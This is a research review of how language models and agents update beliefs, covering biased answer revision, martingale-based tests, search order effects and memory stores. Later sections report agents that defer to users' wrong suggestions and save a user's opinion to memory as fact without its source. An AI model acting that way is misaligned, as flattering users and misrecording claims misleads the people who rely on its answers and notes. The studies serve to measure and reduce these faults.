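| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 0.088 | 18 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.008 | 1.1 |
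| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 95.4% | 96.1% | −0.007 | 0.8 |

Qwen3-32B and GPT-5-mini have almost the same gap, but Qwen3-32B's odds ratio is more than three times as large because that model made far fewer mistakes on agreeing updates. The odds ratio grows very quickly when a model makes almost no mistakes of one kind, so the gap is usually easier to interpret.

Ten model settings and two kinds of puzzle give 20 combinations. The odds ratio was undefined for one, because GPT-5-mini made no mistakes on agreeing updates in the inheritance puzzles. The bias against defeating updates was statistically significant in 17 of the other 19. One of those 17 was Qwen3-32B with reasoning on the default puzzles, where the gap was only 0.008, yet the same model's larger gap of 0.065 on the inheritance puzzles was not significant. This can happen because the significance test used one pair of updates from each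 part of a conversation, while the gap was calculated from all the updates.

Step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on defeating updates in the default puzzles from 31 to 87 per cent. It was the only model that Sadhu and colleagues tested both with and without such reasoning.

### Recognising bad news without changing the answer

In the default puzzles, the model also had to decide whether each new fact strengthened the claim, weakened it or had no effect. When the new fact defeated the claim, GPT-5-mini correctly answered "weakening" 95 per cent of the time but gave the right answer about the claim only 20 per cent of the time. The figures were 85 and 15 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B, and 80 and 31 per cent for Qwen3-32B. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that these models understood the evidence but failed to revise their answers, although the "weakening" answers depended partly on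 which question came first.

So in the supplier audit, asking the assistant whether a complaint counts against the valve maker isn't enough, because it might answer yes and still give the same verdict.

However, the accuracy figures don't show how often the models kept answering "yes", because "unknown" also counts as a mistake when the expected answer is "no". The program treats a blocked conclusion as "no", but "unknown" can be a sensible answer. If the Kitylu isn't made of titanium, the rule about titanium objects no longer applies, but the Kitylu could still be cubic for some other reason.

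The study also helps to separate the two kinds of mistake by measuring how often a model finished with its starting answer when the correct answer had changed. Qwen3-32B did so in 48 per cent of these cases and GPT-5.1 in 43 per cent, so both often failed to revise an outdated answer. GPT-5-mini did so in only 2 per cent, which suggests that many of its mistakes were changes to "unknown".

The comparison also omits updates that should turn a "no" into a "yes". A model biased toward answering "yes" would therefore show a large gap even if it didn't resist evidence. Including those updates would distinguish this bias from resistance to evidence, because only a resistant model would get them wrong.

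### Hiding the model's earlier answer

If a system sticks to an answer because it has already given that answer, removing it from the conversation should make the system more likely to switch. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, using questions about the latitudes of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. They measured the model's confidence from the output probability of each option, rescaled to match the model's actual accuracy. They didn't ask the model to state its confidence, so no earlier figure in the conversation could affect its later answers.

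A second message then told the model about advice from another language model, whose stated accuracy ranged from 50 to 100 per cent. The adviser was fictitious, so Kumaran and colleagues could make it agree, disagree or give no visible answer. The model could see its own first answer in half the conditions, and "xx" replaced it in the other half. With six levels of accuracy, this made 36 conditions. The main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions in each.

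The baseline is the condition with a hidden first answer and no visible advice. It gives the model no useful information, so any change of answer comes from chance or the wording of the second message.

Gemma changed its answer in 13.1 per cent of all trials when it could see its first answer and in 32.5 per cent when it couldn't. When the adviser disagreed, the figures were 39.2 and 85.0 per cent. With its first answer visible, Gemma never changed it unless the adviser disagreed. With the answer hidden, Gemma almost never changed it when the adviser agreed, so the averages imply that it changed about 12 per cent of its answers in the baseline. About a fifth of the difference between 13.1 and 32.5 per cent therefore comes from switching without any useful new information.

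Kumaran and colleagues tested several explanations for why Gemma tended to keep a visible answer. One was that it might have copied the answer without considering the question again. To check, they used an easy task, picking the even number from a pair, and sometimes replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted wrong answers 74.5 per cent of the time and its own correct ones only 8.8 per cent of the time, so it was not just copying.

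The effect was about as strong with invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that text in the prompt outweighs knowledge from training. It disappeared only when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model. Gemma then changed that answer in 33.2 per cent of trials when it was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden.

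Sticking to an earlier answer can be sensible. If a model reached the answer through a long calculation that it can no longer see, the answer is valuable evidence. In this experiment, though, the model had answered immediately, so the earlier answer gave it little information that it couldn't work out again.

### Too stubborn and too easily swayed

The stated accuracy of the adviser makes it possible to calculate how far the model's confidence should have moved. If the model has confidence $p$ in its first answer and an adviser with accuracy $a$ disagrees, Bayes' rule gives

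$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{p\,(1-a)}{p\,(1-a)+(1-p)\,a}$$

If the model's confidence is 0.80 and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees, its new confidence should be 0.63, so it should keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched more often than not whenever its confidence was below 0.77 for an adviser with 50 per cent accuracy, 0.92 for one with 60 per cent and 0.96 for one with 70 per cent. The result for the 50 per cent adviser is the most striking, because on a question with two options that adviser is no better than a coin toss.

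Kumaran and colleagues also divided each change in Gemma's confidence by the change that Bayes' rule required. With the first answer hidden, the average ratio was 2.58 after opposing advice and 1.095 after agreeing advice. The ratio can become very large when the required change is close to zero, so the switching points are easier to trust. But both results show that Gemma gave opposing advice too much weight, which is the reverse of confirmation bias.

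The next table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the Bayesian value, on average.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.001 | +0.210 |
| Agrees | +0.051 | +0.090 |
| Disagrees | −0.300 | +0.086 |

A model can be both stubborn and over-reactive because different parts of the prompt cause the two errors. Gemma treated its own visible answer as extra evidence for that answer, and it also gave too much weight to contradiction. The average effects can be applied roughly to the example above, where the 70 per cent adviser should lower Gemma's confidence from 0.80 to 0.63, a drop of 0.17. When the first answer is hidden, the drop is 2.58 times as large, so confidence falls to about 0.37 and Gemma switches. When the answer is visible, the advice still counts about twice as much as it should, but the visible answer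 adds about 0.21 to Gemma's confidence. The result is about 0.67, close to the correct 0.63, because the two large errors nearly cancel.

An auditor who tested only visible answers and opposing advice would therefore have concluded that Gemma was slightly too resistant to changing its answers, and would have missed the two errors that only the other conditions reveal.

Training that rewards deference to people might explain the over-reaction to opposing advice, but simple deference should also have made the models give too much weight to agreeing advice. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o both stuck to their earlier answers when those were visible and over-reacted to opposing advice. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to visible answers, but Kumaran and colleagues couldn't measure its confidence because its output probabilities were unavailable. All of these models are now old.

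The results seem to contradict DERELAB, in which almost every model resisted counter-evidence. One likely reason is that DERELAB uses a continuous chat, which normally keeps the model's earlier answers in view. An auditor could rerun the puzzles with those answers replaced by "xx" to see how much of the gap disappears. The kind of evidence also differs. A new fact in DERELAB changes the answer only if the model works through the rules again, whereas an adviser supplies an alternative answer that the model can simply adopt.

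### Predicting the change from the starting belief

Few real questions come with a provable answer or an adviser of known accuracy. The Martingale Score of He and colleagues is designed for the rest. It relies on the martingale property, which rules out changes of belief in a predictable direction. For each of many questions, the tester records a starting belief $b$ and the later change $\Delta b$, then fits a straight line:

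$$\Delta b=\beta_0+\beta_1 b+\varepsilon,\qquad\qquad M=\hat\beta_1=\frac{\text{Cov}(\Delta b,\,b)}{\text{Var}(b)}$$

The score $M$ is the slope of the line. If a belief of 0.80 typically rises to 0.82 and a belief of 0.20 typically falls to 0.18, the slope is 0.04/0.60, or about 0.07. A positive score means beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative score means they tend to move back, as they would in a system that over-reacts to new information.

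He and colleagues applied the score to forecasts of real events, disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. Six models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. The models received no special instruction, an instruction to be critical of their own opinion, or an instruction to argue only for it.

With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The averages were 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for disputed opinions. These figures are for a single step of reasoning, so the effect can accumulate. If a belief's distance from 0.5 grows by 10.3% per step, a belief of 0.60 reaches about 0.66 after five steps. Debate seemed to help with forecasts, where 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

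The instructions had little effect on the average score. Across all the tests, it was 0.075 with no instruction, 0.072 with the instruction to be critical and 0.082 with the instruction to argue for the existing opinion. That last instruction should have produced strong entrenchment everywhere, but the only three negative scores for step-by-step reasoning came from models that had received it, all when judging papers. These models may have started from such extreme positions that their beliefs had more room to move back than to go further. The score failed to detect entrenchment where the experimenters had tried to create it.

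Martingale Scores further from zero were associated with worse forecasts. He and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. For step-by-step forecasts, the Brier score was slightly below 0.25 at a Martingale Score of zero and above 0.25 at a Martingale Score of 0.04. The comparison ignored the sign of the Martingale Score, so it can't show that entrenchment does more harm than over-reaction. He and colleagues found no link between Martingale Score and accuracy for decisions about papers, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too inconsistent to serve as correct answers.

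It is also unclear whose beliefs the score measures. GPT-4o read each chain of reasoning and gave a probability after every step, but it was told to give its own assessment as an independent observer. Two people did the same for about 20 questions each, and their probabilities correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72. GPT-4o's readings were therefore reasonably consistent with theirs, but the model under test might have given different probabilities if asked. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) avoids this problem by applying the martingale property directly to a model's successive predictions.

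### A rational reasoner can fail

The martingale property describes the belief changes a reasoner expects, given its own beliefs, whereas the Martingale Score uses the changes that actually happen. These agree on average only if the starting beliefs match the real frequencies. Augenblick and Rabin explicitly assume this in their own test, which considers a Bayesian whose prior equals the objective probability.

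Without that condition, perfect reasoning can produce a terrible score. Suppose a cautious assistant gives half of a firm's suppliers a 0.7 chance of being reliable and the other half a 0.3 chance. In fact, 90 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second are reliable. Conclusive inspection reports then arrive, and the assistant correctly moves every belief to 1 or 0. The average belief rises from 0.7 to 0.9 in the first group and falls from 0.3 to 0.1 in the second. The slope is

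$$M=\frac{0.2-(-0.2)}{0.7-0.3}=1$$

This looks like extreme entrenchment, although every revision was right. An overconfident assistant that started at 0.9 and 0.1 when the true rates were 0.7 and 0.3 would instead score −0.5, which looks like over-reaction.

Hesitant first guesses followed by sound reasoning could therefore explain part of the positive scores that He and colleagues found. The forecasts are evidence against this as the main explanation, because those with larger scores were worse, when sound reasoning should have made them better.

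The score can also miss faults. If an assistant became 0.05 more favourable about every supplier as it reasoned, its beliefs would move predictably, but the score would be zero because the change wouldn't depend on the starting belief. The auditor should check the average change as well as the slope. Entrenchment on some questions can also cancel out over-reaction on others, so a single average could hide the mix of over- and under-reaction that Augenblick and colleagues found in people.

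### Noise that looks like over-reaction

Errors in measuring the starting belief also distort the score. Suppose an assistant's belief stays at 0.60, but the first measurement is 0.70. The next measurement will probably be closer to 0.60, so the belief will appear to have fallen. A first measurement that is too low makes the belief appear to rise. Both errors push the slope downwards.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, worked out the size of this distortion. Let $M^*$ be the score without noise, $V$ the variance of the true starting beliefs and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the measurement error. With many questions, the measured score approaches

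$$M=\frac{M^*V-\sigma^2}{V+\sigma^2}$$

If the true score is 0.08 and the noise has only 8 per cent as much variance as the beliefs, the measured score is zero and an auditor would see no entrenchment. Akke and colleagues also simulated a perfect Bayesian and added a realistic amount of noise to its beliefs. It scored −0.035 instead of zero. That error is about as large as the average score of 0.037 that He and colleagues found for forecasts, so real entrenchment may be stronger than they reported. There may also be some entrenchment in debates, where the scores were near zero. The same noise makes Augenblick and Rabin's test show too much movement, so the two tests can agree and both be wrong.

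The remedy is to bring in an extra measurement from one step earlier. Its error has nothing to do with the errors in the two later measurements, so the noise drops out of

$$\tilde M=\frac{\text{Cov}(b_{t+1}-b_t,\;b_{t-1})}{\text{Cov}(b_t,\;b_{t-1})}$$

With this correction, the simulated Bayesian scored 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. The method needs at least three measurements for each question, and it assumes that errors at different steps are unrelated. That assumption may fail for He and colleagues' data, because GPT-4o filled in the beliefs for a whole chain of reasoning at once. If its estimates were too favourable throughout a chain, those persistent errors would lower the score less than unrelated errors would, and the correction wouldn't fully remove them.

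Akke and colleagues applied the corrected score to five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose batches of experiments to find, for example, the best conditions for a chemical reaction, and saw each batch's results before choosing the next. GPT-5-mini read their reasoning and estimated how likely the models thought each option was to belong to the best combination. The scores were negative throughout, so the models appeared to over-react to new results. This remained true when the prompt replaced the chemistry with arbitrary labels such as types of car or tree.

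The changes after the first batch of results were the largest, about three times the size of later ones. An overconfident starting belief would produce the same pattern, so the negative scores don't prove that the models misread the data. But the scores do fit Kumaran and colleagues' results, in which Gemma became more confident when it saw only its own answer and lost too much confidence when someone disagreed. Similarly, the study by He and colleagues mostly tested models reasoning without new evidence and found that their beliefs grew more extreme, while Akke and colleagues supplied new evidence and found that beliefs swung too far.

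### Choosing a test for the supplier assistant

To use DERELAB's method, an auditor needs questions with provable answers. The supplier notes rarely provide these, but the firm's purchasing rules might. For example, if certified suppliers are generally eligible for orders and the valve maker loses its certificate, the auditor may be able to use the rules to determine whether it is still eligible. The auditor can then compare the assistant's accuracy after news that supports its last answer and after news that overturns it. This test would not show whether the assistant gives one late delivery the right weight, because no rule determines what that weight should be.

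Kumaran and colleagues' method requires the auditor to control everything the assistant can see. If the assistant has also saved its verdict, "Supplier is reliable", in its memory store, the auditor has to delete it from both the store and the conversation. The Bayesian comparison also requires a source of known accuracy, such as an invented inspector who is right 70 per cent of the time. If the developer doesn't provide output probabilities, the auditor can still compare how often the assistant changes its answer when its first verdict is visible and when it is hidden.

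The Martingale Score needs neither of these, but it needs many questions. If starting beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the changes one of 0.10, the standard error of the score is about

$$\frac{0.10}{0.25\sqrt{n}}=\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{n}}$$

for $n$ independent questions. To distinguish a score of 0.037 from zero by two standard errors, the auditor needs about 470 questions. A score of 0.103 would take only about 60. Several measurements from one long chain of reasoning don't count as independent questions, and a firm with thirty suppliers may not have enough.

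The auditor still needs some known answers. A positive score could come from cautious first guesses, and the only way to find out is to compare those guesses with what happened. The firm would therefore need delivery records for at least some suppliers, to check whether about 70 per cent of those the assistant first rated at 0.7 turned out to be reliable.

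## At which step does the error enter, and does memory preserve it?

An assistant can correctly weigh every note it reads and still reach the wrong answer because of which notes it read. *Selective-Memory Equilibrium* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2024) gives an economic theory of this problem. The agent in the model is more likely to remember some experiences than others, and it applies Bayes' rule to the ones it remembers as if they were the only ones it had.

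If each note for the valve maker has a likelihood ratio of 2 and each note against has a ratio of 1/2, the balanced store of twelve supplier notes supports a probability of 0.5. If the retriever returns four notes for and two against, a model that multiplies the ratios correctly gets odds of $2^4\times(1/2)^2=4$, or a probability of 0.8.

More experience doesn't correct biased recall. Suppose half of all orders are good, and the agent recalls two thirds of the good ones but only a third of the bad ones. As orders accumulate, it becomes more certain that two orders in three are good. If it recalled both kinds equally often, its estimate would approach the true half despite the forgetting.

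Confirmation bias can enter the same way. In one version of the model, the agent is more likely to remember experiences that its favoured hypothesis made likely. Similarly, an assistant that put its current verdict into its search queries might retrieve more evidence that fits the verdict, even if it read every result fairly.

The theory also explains why the final answer can't reveal where the error entered. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, when an agent's choice is clearly the best one given its beliefs, an agent with perfect memory and mistaken assumptions could behave exactly like one with selective memory. But the two agents react differently when the feedback changes. An agent that remembers good news better will recall more bad news if the two arrive together. An auditor could test this by putting a late delivery and a passed inspection in the same note. Recording what the system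 does at every step is more direct.

### Ten agents and a page of search results

Xiao and Yu did this with ten models from five developers in their fictional worlds. The agents had one tool for keyword search, which returned a title and a nine-word snippet for each of up to three documents, and another for opening a single document in full. The logs therefore show which evidence the search returned and which the agent chose to open.

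The first experiment tested the order of the results. In one world, the question was who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents named Ines Ashdown, the correct answer, and two named Maren Morrow. The first page of results always had one document for each name and one neutral document, and only the order of the two names changed. The agent could use its tools three times.

Putting the wrong name first made agents more likely to give it as their answer. The increase ranged from 7.6 percentage points for GLM-5 to 66 for MiniMax M2.5 and was detectable in nine of the ten models. The exception was Claude Fable 5, which returned so many empty answers that even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

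When the prompt supplied all five relevant documents in full, with no searching, only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable order effect, of 7.5 points. This suggests that order matters more when an agent has to find its evidence, although Xiao and Yu acknowledge that the amount of evidence also differed. The five documents favoured the correct name by three to two, while the first page of results had one document for each name, so an agent with two actions left may have used position to break the tie.

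GLM-5 showed the smallest effect because it rarely chose a name, not because it was resistant to the order in which the names appeared. It gave no choice in 89 per cent of runs. When the wrong name came first, it chose a name in only about 9 per cent of runs, and nearly all of those answers were wrong.

The logs show that Claude Opus 5 and MiniMax reached the wrong answer in different ways. When the wrong name came first, Opus opened a document supporting the right name in 58 of 200 runs and never gave the wrong answer in those runs. It gave the wrong answer in 43 per cent of the other 142. MiniMax opened such a document in 181 runs and still gave the wrong answer in 66 per cent of them. The agents chose what to open, so these figures don't prove that making Opus open the document would have prevented its mistakes.

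The size of the effect also depended on the rules of the test. Opus 5's effect was 26 points in the final version, but in earlier versions it was 7 points under one set of rules and 36 under another. Those earlier versions enforced the limit on tool use differently and did not always keep the same documents on the page.

### Carrying on down a dead end

In the second experiment, the agent's context already contained a record of up to ten searches along a path that led nowhere. One question asked which organisation the curator of the fictional Norwick Trials had founded. The answer lay along a chain of four documents about the curator, but the earlier searches had followed a member of the organising committee. The agent counted as having switched if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the useful chain.

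A long record might distract an agent whatever it contains. Xiao and Yu therefore made a neutral record with the same number of steps and nearly the same length, built from irrelevant documents. Qwen3-Next switched in every run with no record, in 87 per cent with the neutral record and in 23.5 per cent with the dead-end record. The total fall splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{100-23.5}_{76.5}=\underbrace{(100-87)}_{13}+\underbrace{(87-23.5)}_{63.5}$$

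Length and clutter account for 13 points, and the content of the dead end accounts for the other 63.5. The content had a smaller effect on seven other models, between 3.6 and 17.4 points, and no effect on MiniMax.

Xiao and Yu call this a test of sunk cost, the tendency to persist with something because of what one has already put into it. One classic explanation is that people persist because they feel responsible for their earlier decisions. But telling the agents that a previous assistant had done the searches made no detectable difference. The agents may have just continued in the direction set by the text in their context. That is still a problem for an assistant with a memory store, because notes about yesterday's failed search could influence today's search.

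### Starting from a wrong hypothesis

The third experiment comes closest to testing for confirmation bias. The user asked a question, such as who wrote the fictional Tannerholt Meridian Tables. In some runs, the user also said what they believed the answer was, but admitted they were unsure and asked the agent to check. Three firsthand records from the time named the correct author, and three later records named the wrong one. The agent could use its tools up to eight times.

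A wrong suggestion lowered the accuracy of six of the nine models that could be compared. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell relative to runs without a suggestion, with negative figures for rises. The last column covers only the runs in which the agent opened counter-evidence after a wrong suggestion.

| Model | Fall in accuracy | Fall in surfacing counter-evidence | Fall in opening it | Wrong answer despite opening it |
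|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12% of 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0% of 66 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6% of 51 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45% of 135 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25% of 146 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18% of 148 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0% of 154 |

Luna's errors began at the search step. Its searches returned counter-evidence in 76 per cent of runs without a suggestion, but in only 20.5 per cent of runs with a wrong suggestion. Luna rarely went wrong once it had opened a document containing counter-evidence. Qwen3-Next usually had the counter-evidence in its search results but didn't open it.

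With the suggestion, MiniMax surfaced counter-evidence as often as without it and opened it only slightly less often. In runs where it opened the counter-evidence, it still gave the wrong answer 45 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent without the suggestion. MiniMax was already poor at settling conflicts between documents, and the suggestion made it worse.

### Why more counter-evidence didn't always help

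If the agents were overlooking opposing evidence, telling them to look for it should have helped. Xiao and Yu tried two instructions after the wrong suggestion, one to search for evidence against the agent's leading hypothesis and the other to open at least one source for each candidate.

The first instruction raised the share of runs in which Luna opened counter-evidence by 34 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 30 points. Sol gained about 40 points on both measures. MiniMax opened counter-evidence 7 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. The second instruction lowered MiniMax's accuracy by 12.5 points.

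MiniMax mainly had trouble weighing the documents. To answer correctly, an agent has to recognize that a firsthand record from the time deserves more trust than a later attribution, and opening another document doesn't supply that judgment. The first instruction can also backfire, because an agent that has already found the right answer must look for evidence against it, and each of these worlds contains three documents that provide some.

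With the instruction, GLM-5 improved by 30 points but opened counter-evidence only 1.5 points more often. It had declined to answer in 22 per cent of the runs without the instruction, so part of the gain may come from declining less often.

Xiao and Yu point out several other explanations for the harm done by wrong suggestions. The agents may trust users, or want to agree with them, without generally preferring confirming evidence. Correct suggestions raised accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points, and Luna was again the most affected, as would be expected if the agents trust users. When agents had to state their own hypothesis before searching, the changes in accuracy were smaller and mostly undetectable. But those hypotheses were sometimes right, so the comparison can't show whether it matters who proposed the hypothesis.

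The search tool may also have exaggerated Luna's problem. Luna included the suggested name in 79 per cent of its queries, compared with 14 per cent when it had not been given a wrong suggestion. The tool ranked documents by the words they shared with the query, so a query containing "Maren Corvane" brought up documents about Maren Corvane. Searching for a suggested name is a natural way to start checking it, and a retriever less dependent on exact words might have returned evidence on both sides. Sending matched queries to the same tool would show how much of the imbalance came from the wording.

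The results for Fable 5 are inconclusive because it gave no usable answer in 63 of 200 runs without a suggestion and 31 of 200 runs with a wrong suggestion. Depending on what those answers would have been, the wrong suggestion could have lowered its accuracy by as much as 17 points or raised it by as much as 30.

### When a remark becomes a record

In all these experiments the error goes no further than the answer, but an assistant with a memory store may save it. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, which focuses on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. In each of 1,600 tasks, a user made a doubtful claim during a five-turn chat. The researchers then erased the conversation, kept any notes the agent had chosen to write, and asked three neutral questions in a new chat.

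In one task, the user says that throwing belongings away is never right and recommends a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. Later, the user asks for a decluttering guide for clients. The agent tells the clients to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving, because its notes list the method as the user's preference.

The main measure was how often later answers relied on the claim. Across sixteen models and two agent frameworks, they did so in 68.1 per cent of runs when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6 per cent when it hadn't. The second figure is a useful baseline because the later questions could lead an agent to a similar answer even if it had saved nothing.

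The difference of 32.5 points may overstate the effect of the note, because the agents chose what to save. An agent that found a claim convincing would be more likely both to save it and to reach the same view later. Comparing runs of the same task reduced the difference to 28.4 points but couldn't fully remove this problem. Randomly adding the same note to half the runs would remove it.

Newer models relied on the claims less, but they still relied on a claim more when it was saved in their notes. For the latest generation in four model families, the rate was 40.8 per cent with a saved claim and 16.8 per cent without one. For their predecessors, the rates were 75.9 and 47.3 per cent.

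The agent also changed claims when it wrote them to memory. In 38.8 per cent of the runs, it recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning an opinion into a fact, and in 25 per cent it dropped the source. "The manager finds the valve maker unreliable" could become "The valve maker is unreliable." A later model reading that note can't discount the claim as the manager's opinion, because the note doesn't mark it as one.

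The way a user presented a claim influenced whether an agent saved it. In the Hermes-Agent framework, agents saved 74 per cent of claims when the user presented them as a signed note to remember, and 23 per cent of the same claims when presented as a passing opinion. An auditor testing whether a system writes errors into memory therefore needs to vary the phrasing of claims as well as their content.

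### Retrieved, read and misused

Once a doubtful memory is stored, a system may fail to find better evidence, or it may find that evidence and still rely on the memory. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven memory systems on tasks where a user's past beliefs should sometimes guide the answer and sometimes not. On factual questions, where those beliefs should not guide the answer, every system did worse than the same model without memory. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 74.3 per cent without memory to between 56.3 and 63.4 per cent with it.

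With the small model Qwen3-8B, three of the systems made 61 to 62 per cent of their errors after retrieving the relevant memory. But when a user's memory conflicted with verified evidence, A-Mem and LightMem failed at different steps. A-Mem always retrieved both the memory and the evidence but answered correctly only 26 per cent of the time. LightMem retrieved only the memory in 89 per cent of cases and answered none of those correctly. Better retrieval might help LightMem, but A-Mem was already retrieving the evidence needed to answer correctly.

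Telling the model to use memory cautiously improved accuracy on those conflicts by 31.6 points when DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the full conversation in its prompt. But the same instruction lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points on tasks such as personal recommendations, where the memory should have shaped the answer.

Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average scores by 10 to 28 points. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the question strengthens the influence of misleading memories. But scores fell most on the personal recommendations, where following the memory was correct. A simpler explanation is that the models treated the question as a sign that their answers were wrong, like the models that overreacted to an adviser's disagreement in the city-latitude experiments.

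Even accurate memories can mislead. *MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) has 1,050 cases in which something sensible in an earlier conversation later misleads the model. In one, the user and the model have solved several number puzzles using only basic arithmetic. The next puzzle is to make 24 from 4, 1, 1 and 1, which needs a factorial ($4!=24$). The model finds this solution only when it doesn't have the memory. The benchmark also has 200 cases that plant a false belief, but in the others the memory is valid in its original setting.

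Gemini 3 Flash scored 85.2 per cent without memory and between 54.7 and 71.2 per cent with it, depending on which of five methods supplied the memory. The researchers chose cases where memory was likely to mislead, so these figures don't show that memory does more harm than good overall.

The study's control condition is its strongest part. In cases where the user moves to a new task with different requirements, the model scored 92.3 per cent with no memory, 94.4 per cent with a history that contained no trap, and 31.1 per cent with the trap. The extra reading evidently did not cause the drop. A quarter of the history was enough to lower the score to 36 per cent.

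### The first wrong step

A wrong memory can influence an agent at its first action or later in a long task. Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, separated these possibilities by changing when the memory was visible. Their agents worked through tasks on websites with plausible but wrong advice in view, either at the first step, at every step or only after they had started. (The researchers also built a benchmark of their own called MemTrapBench, which is unrelated to the one above.)

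With the wrong advice always in view, five models each followed it at the first step in 63 to 72 per cent of tasks, but the effect on their success varied much more. Among the tasks where the model complied, Gemma-4-E4B's success rate fell from 23 to 21 per cent, while Qwen3.5-27B's fell from 49 to 23.5 per cent. Gemma, the weaker model, lost less because it would have failed most of those tasks anyway.

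Giving Qwen3.5-27B the advice at every step did significantly more harm than giving it once, so the first mistake wasn't the only cause. The model's figures may be inflated, though, because the 77 tasks were ones whose outcome had changed when either this model or a smaller related one was given a memory at the first step.

### Repairing the answer or the record

A correction in conversation may leave the source of the error in place. *MemDoctor* (2026) reports that when researchers planted errors in an agent's memory, 80 per cent of the altered values were still there at the end of the conversation, and they raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 points. The agents cited the altered record in 97 per cent of those wrong answers. When a model had to diagnose an answer already identified as wrong, it mostly traced the fault to the answering step, because the record seemed to support what the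 agent had said.

A citation can therefore mislead an auditor. If the assistant cites "Supplier missed three deadlines" and the store contains those words, the answer looks well grounded. Only the delivery log would show that the supplier missed just one deadline. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends that every memory carry its source, the time it was written and a history of its changes, and describes such records as underdeveloped.

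Mao and colleagues compared several repairs on one model, MiniMax-M3. On questions in the same subject area as the claim, the failure rate in Hermes-Agent fell from 36.3 to 33.6 per cent when users took the claim back in conversation. It fell to 30.3 per cent, close to the rate without a saved claim, when users asked the agent to correct or delete its note. About three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after two such requests, so a correction stored beside a claim may be enough to weaken it.

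A strong instruction not to save such claims worked about as well, reducing the share of runs with a saved claim from 22.8 to 14.2 per cent and the overall failure rate from 35.3 to 29.3 per cent. In their study of social prejudice, Ma and colleagues found a similar advantage for acting early. A standing instruction to be fair had a small effect that faded as memories accumulated, while a fairness tag added to each exchange before storage cut the growth in prejudice by more than half.

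*When Errors Become Memories* (2026) separates two ways an error can reach later turns: through updates to memory and through the questions that follow from a wrong answer. Memory was usually the stronger route. Repairing memory worked better than repairing the questions, and repairing both removed almost all of the error.

Deleting a bad record may not correct the error. Suppose an assistant wrongly concludes that a valve maker responds only to phone calls, saves this as a rule, and stops sending emails. Months later someone deletes the rule, but the logs show dozens of successful calls and no answered emails, so the assistant infers the rule again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction.

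Their remedy is to keep the records of what happened, work out advice afresh for each task, and discard it afterwards. This had the highest success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. Storing raw records also beat storing only inferred rules in seven of the nine. These results favour keeping the original evidence, but they don't show how often errors in earlier rules carry over into later ones. The direct evidence for carry-over is an association between earlier and later rules, which could also arise because both were drawn from similar tasks. The remedy also leaves all the records in place, including any that a bad rule helped to create.

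### One observation, many reports

Memory can also strengthen an error by repeating it. For example, the assistant notes a late order, a summary includes it, the manager quotes the summary, and the assistant saves the manager's remark. This adds three records to the memory store without adding any evidence.

In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) define the correct response by tracing every report back to the observations behind it. If a new report leads only to observations the model has already counted, the model's belief should stay the same. They trained two small models to estimate probabilities from such reports, then added eight reports in a row that only passed on earlier ones. They stated the source of each one in the prompt.

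The log odds still moved by an average of 1.0 for one model and 1.1 for the other. A shift of 1.0 would take a belief of 0.50 to 0.73 or 0.27. The measure ignores direction, so although the beliefs were unstable under repetition, they may not always have moved towards the repeated claim.

Extra training on pairs of histories with the same underlying evidence cut this drift by 89 to 91 per cent. A model could achieve that by ignoring all new reports, so to check for this, Huang and colleagues also compared reports that were identical except for their stated origin. The trained models correctly responded much more strongly to a new observation than to a copy.

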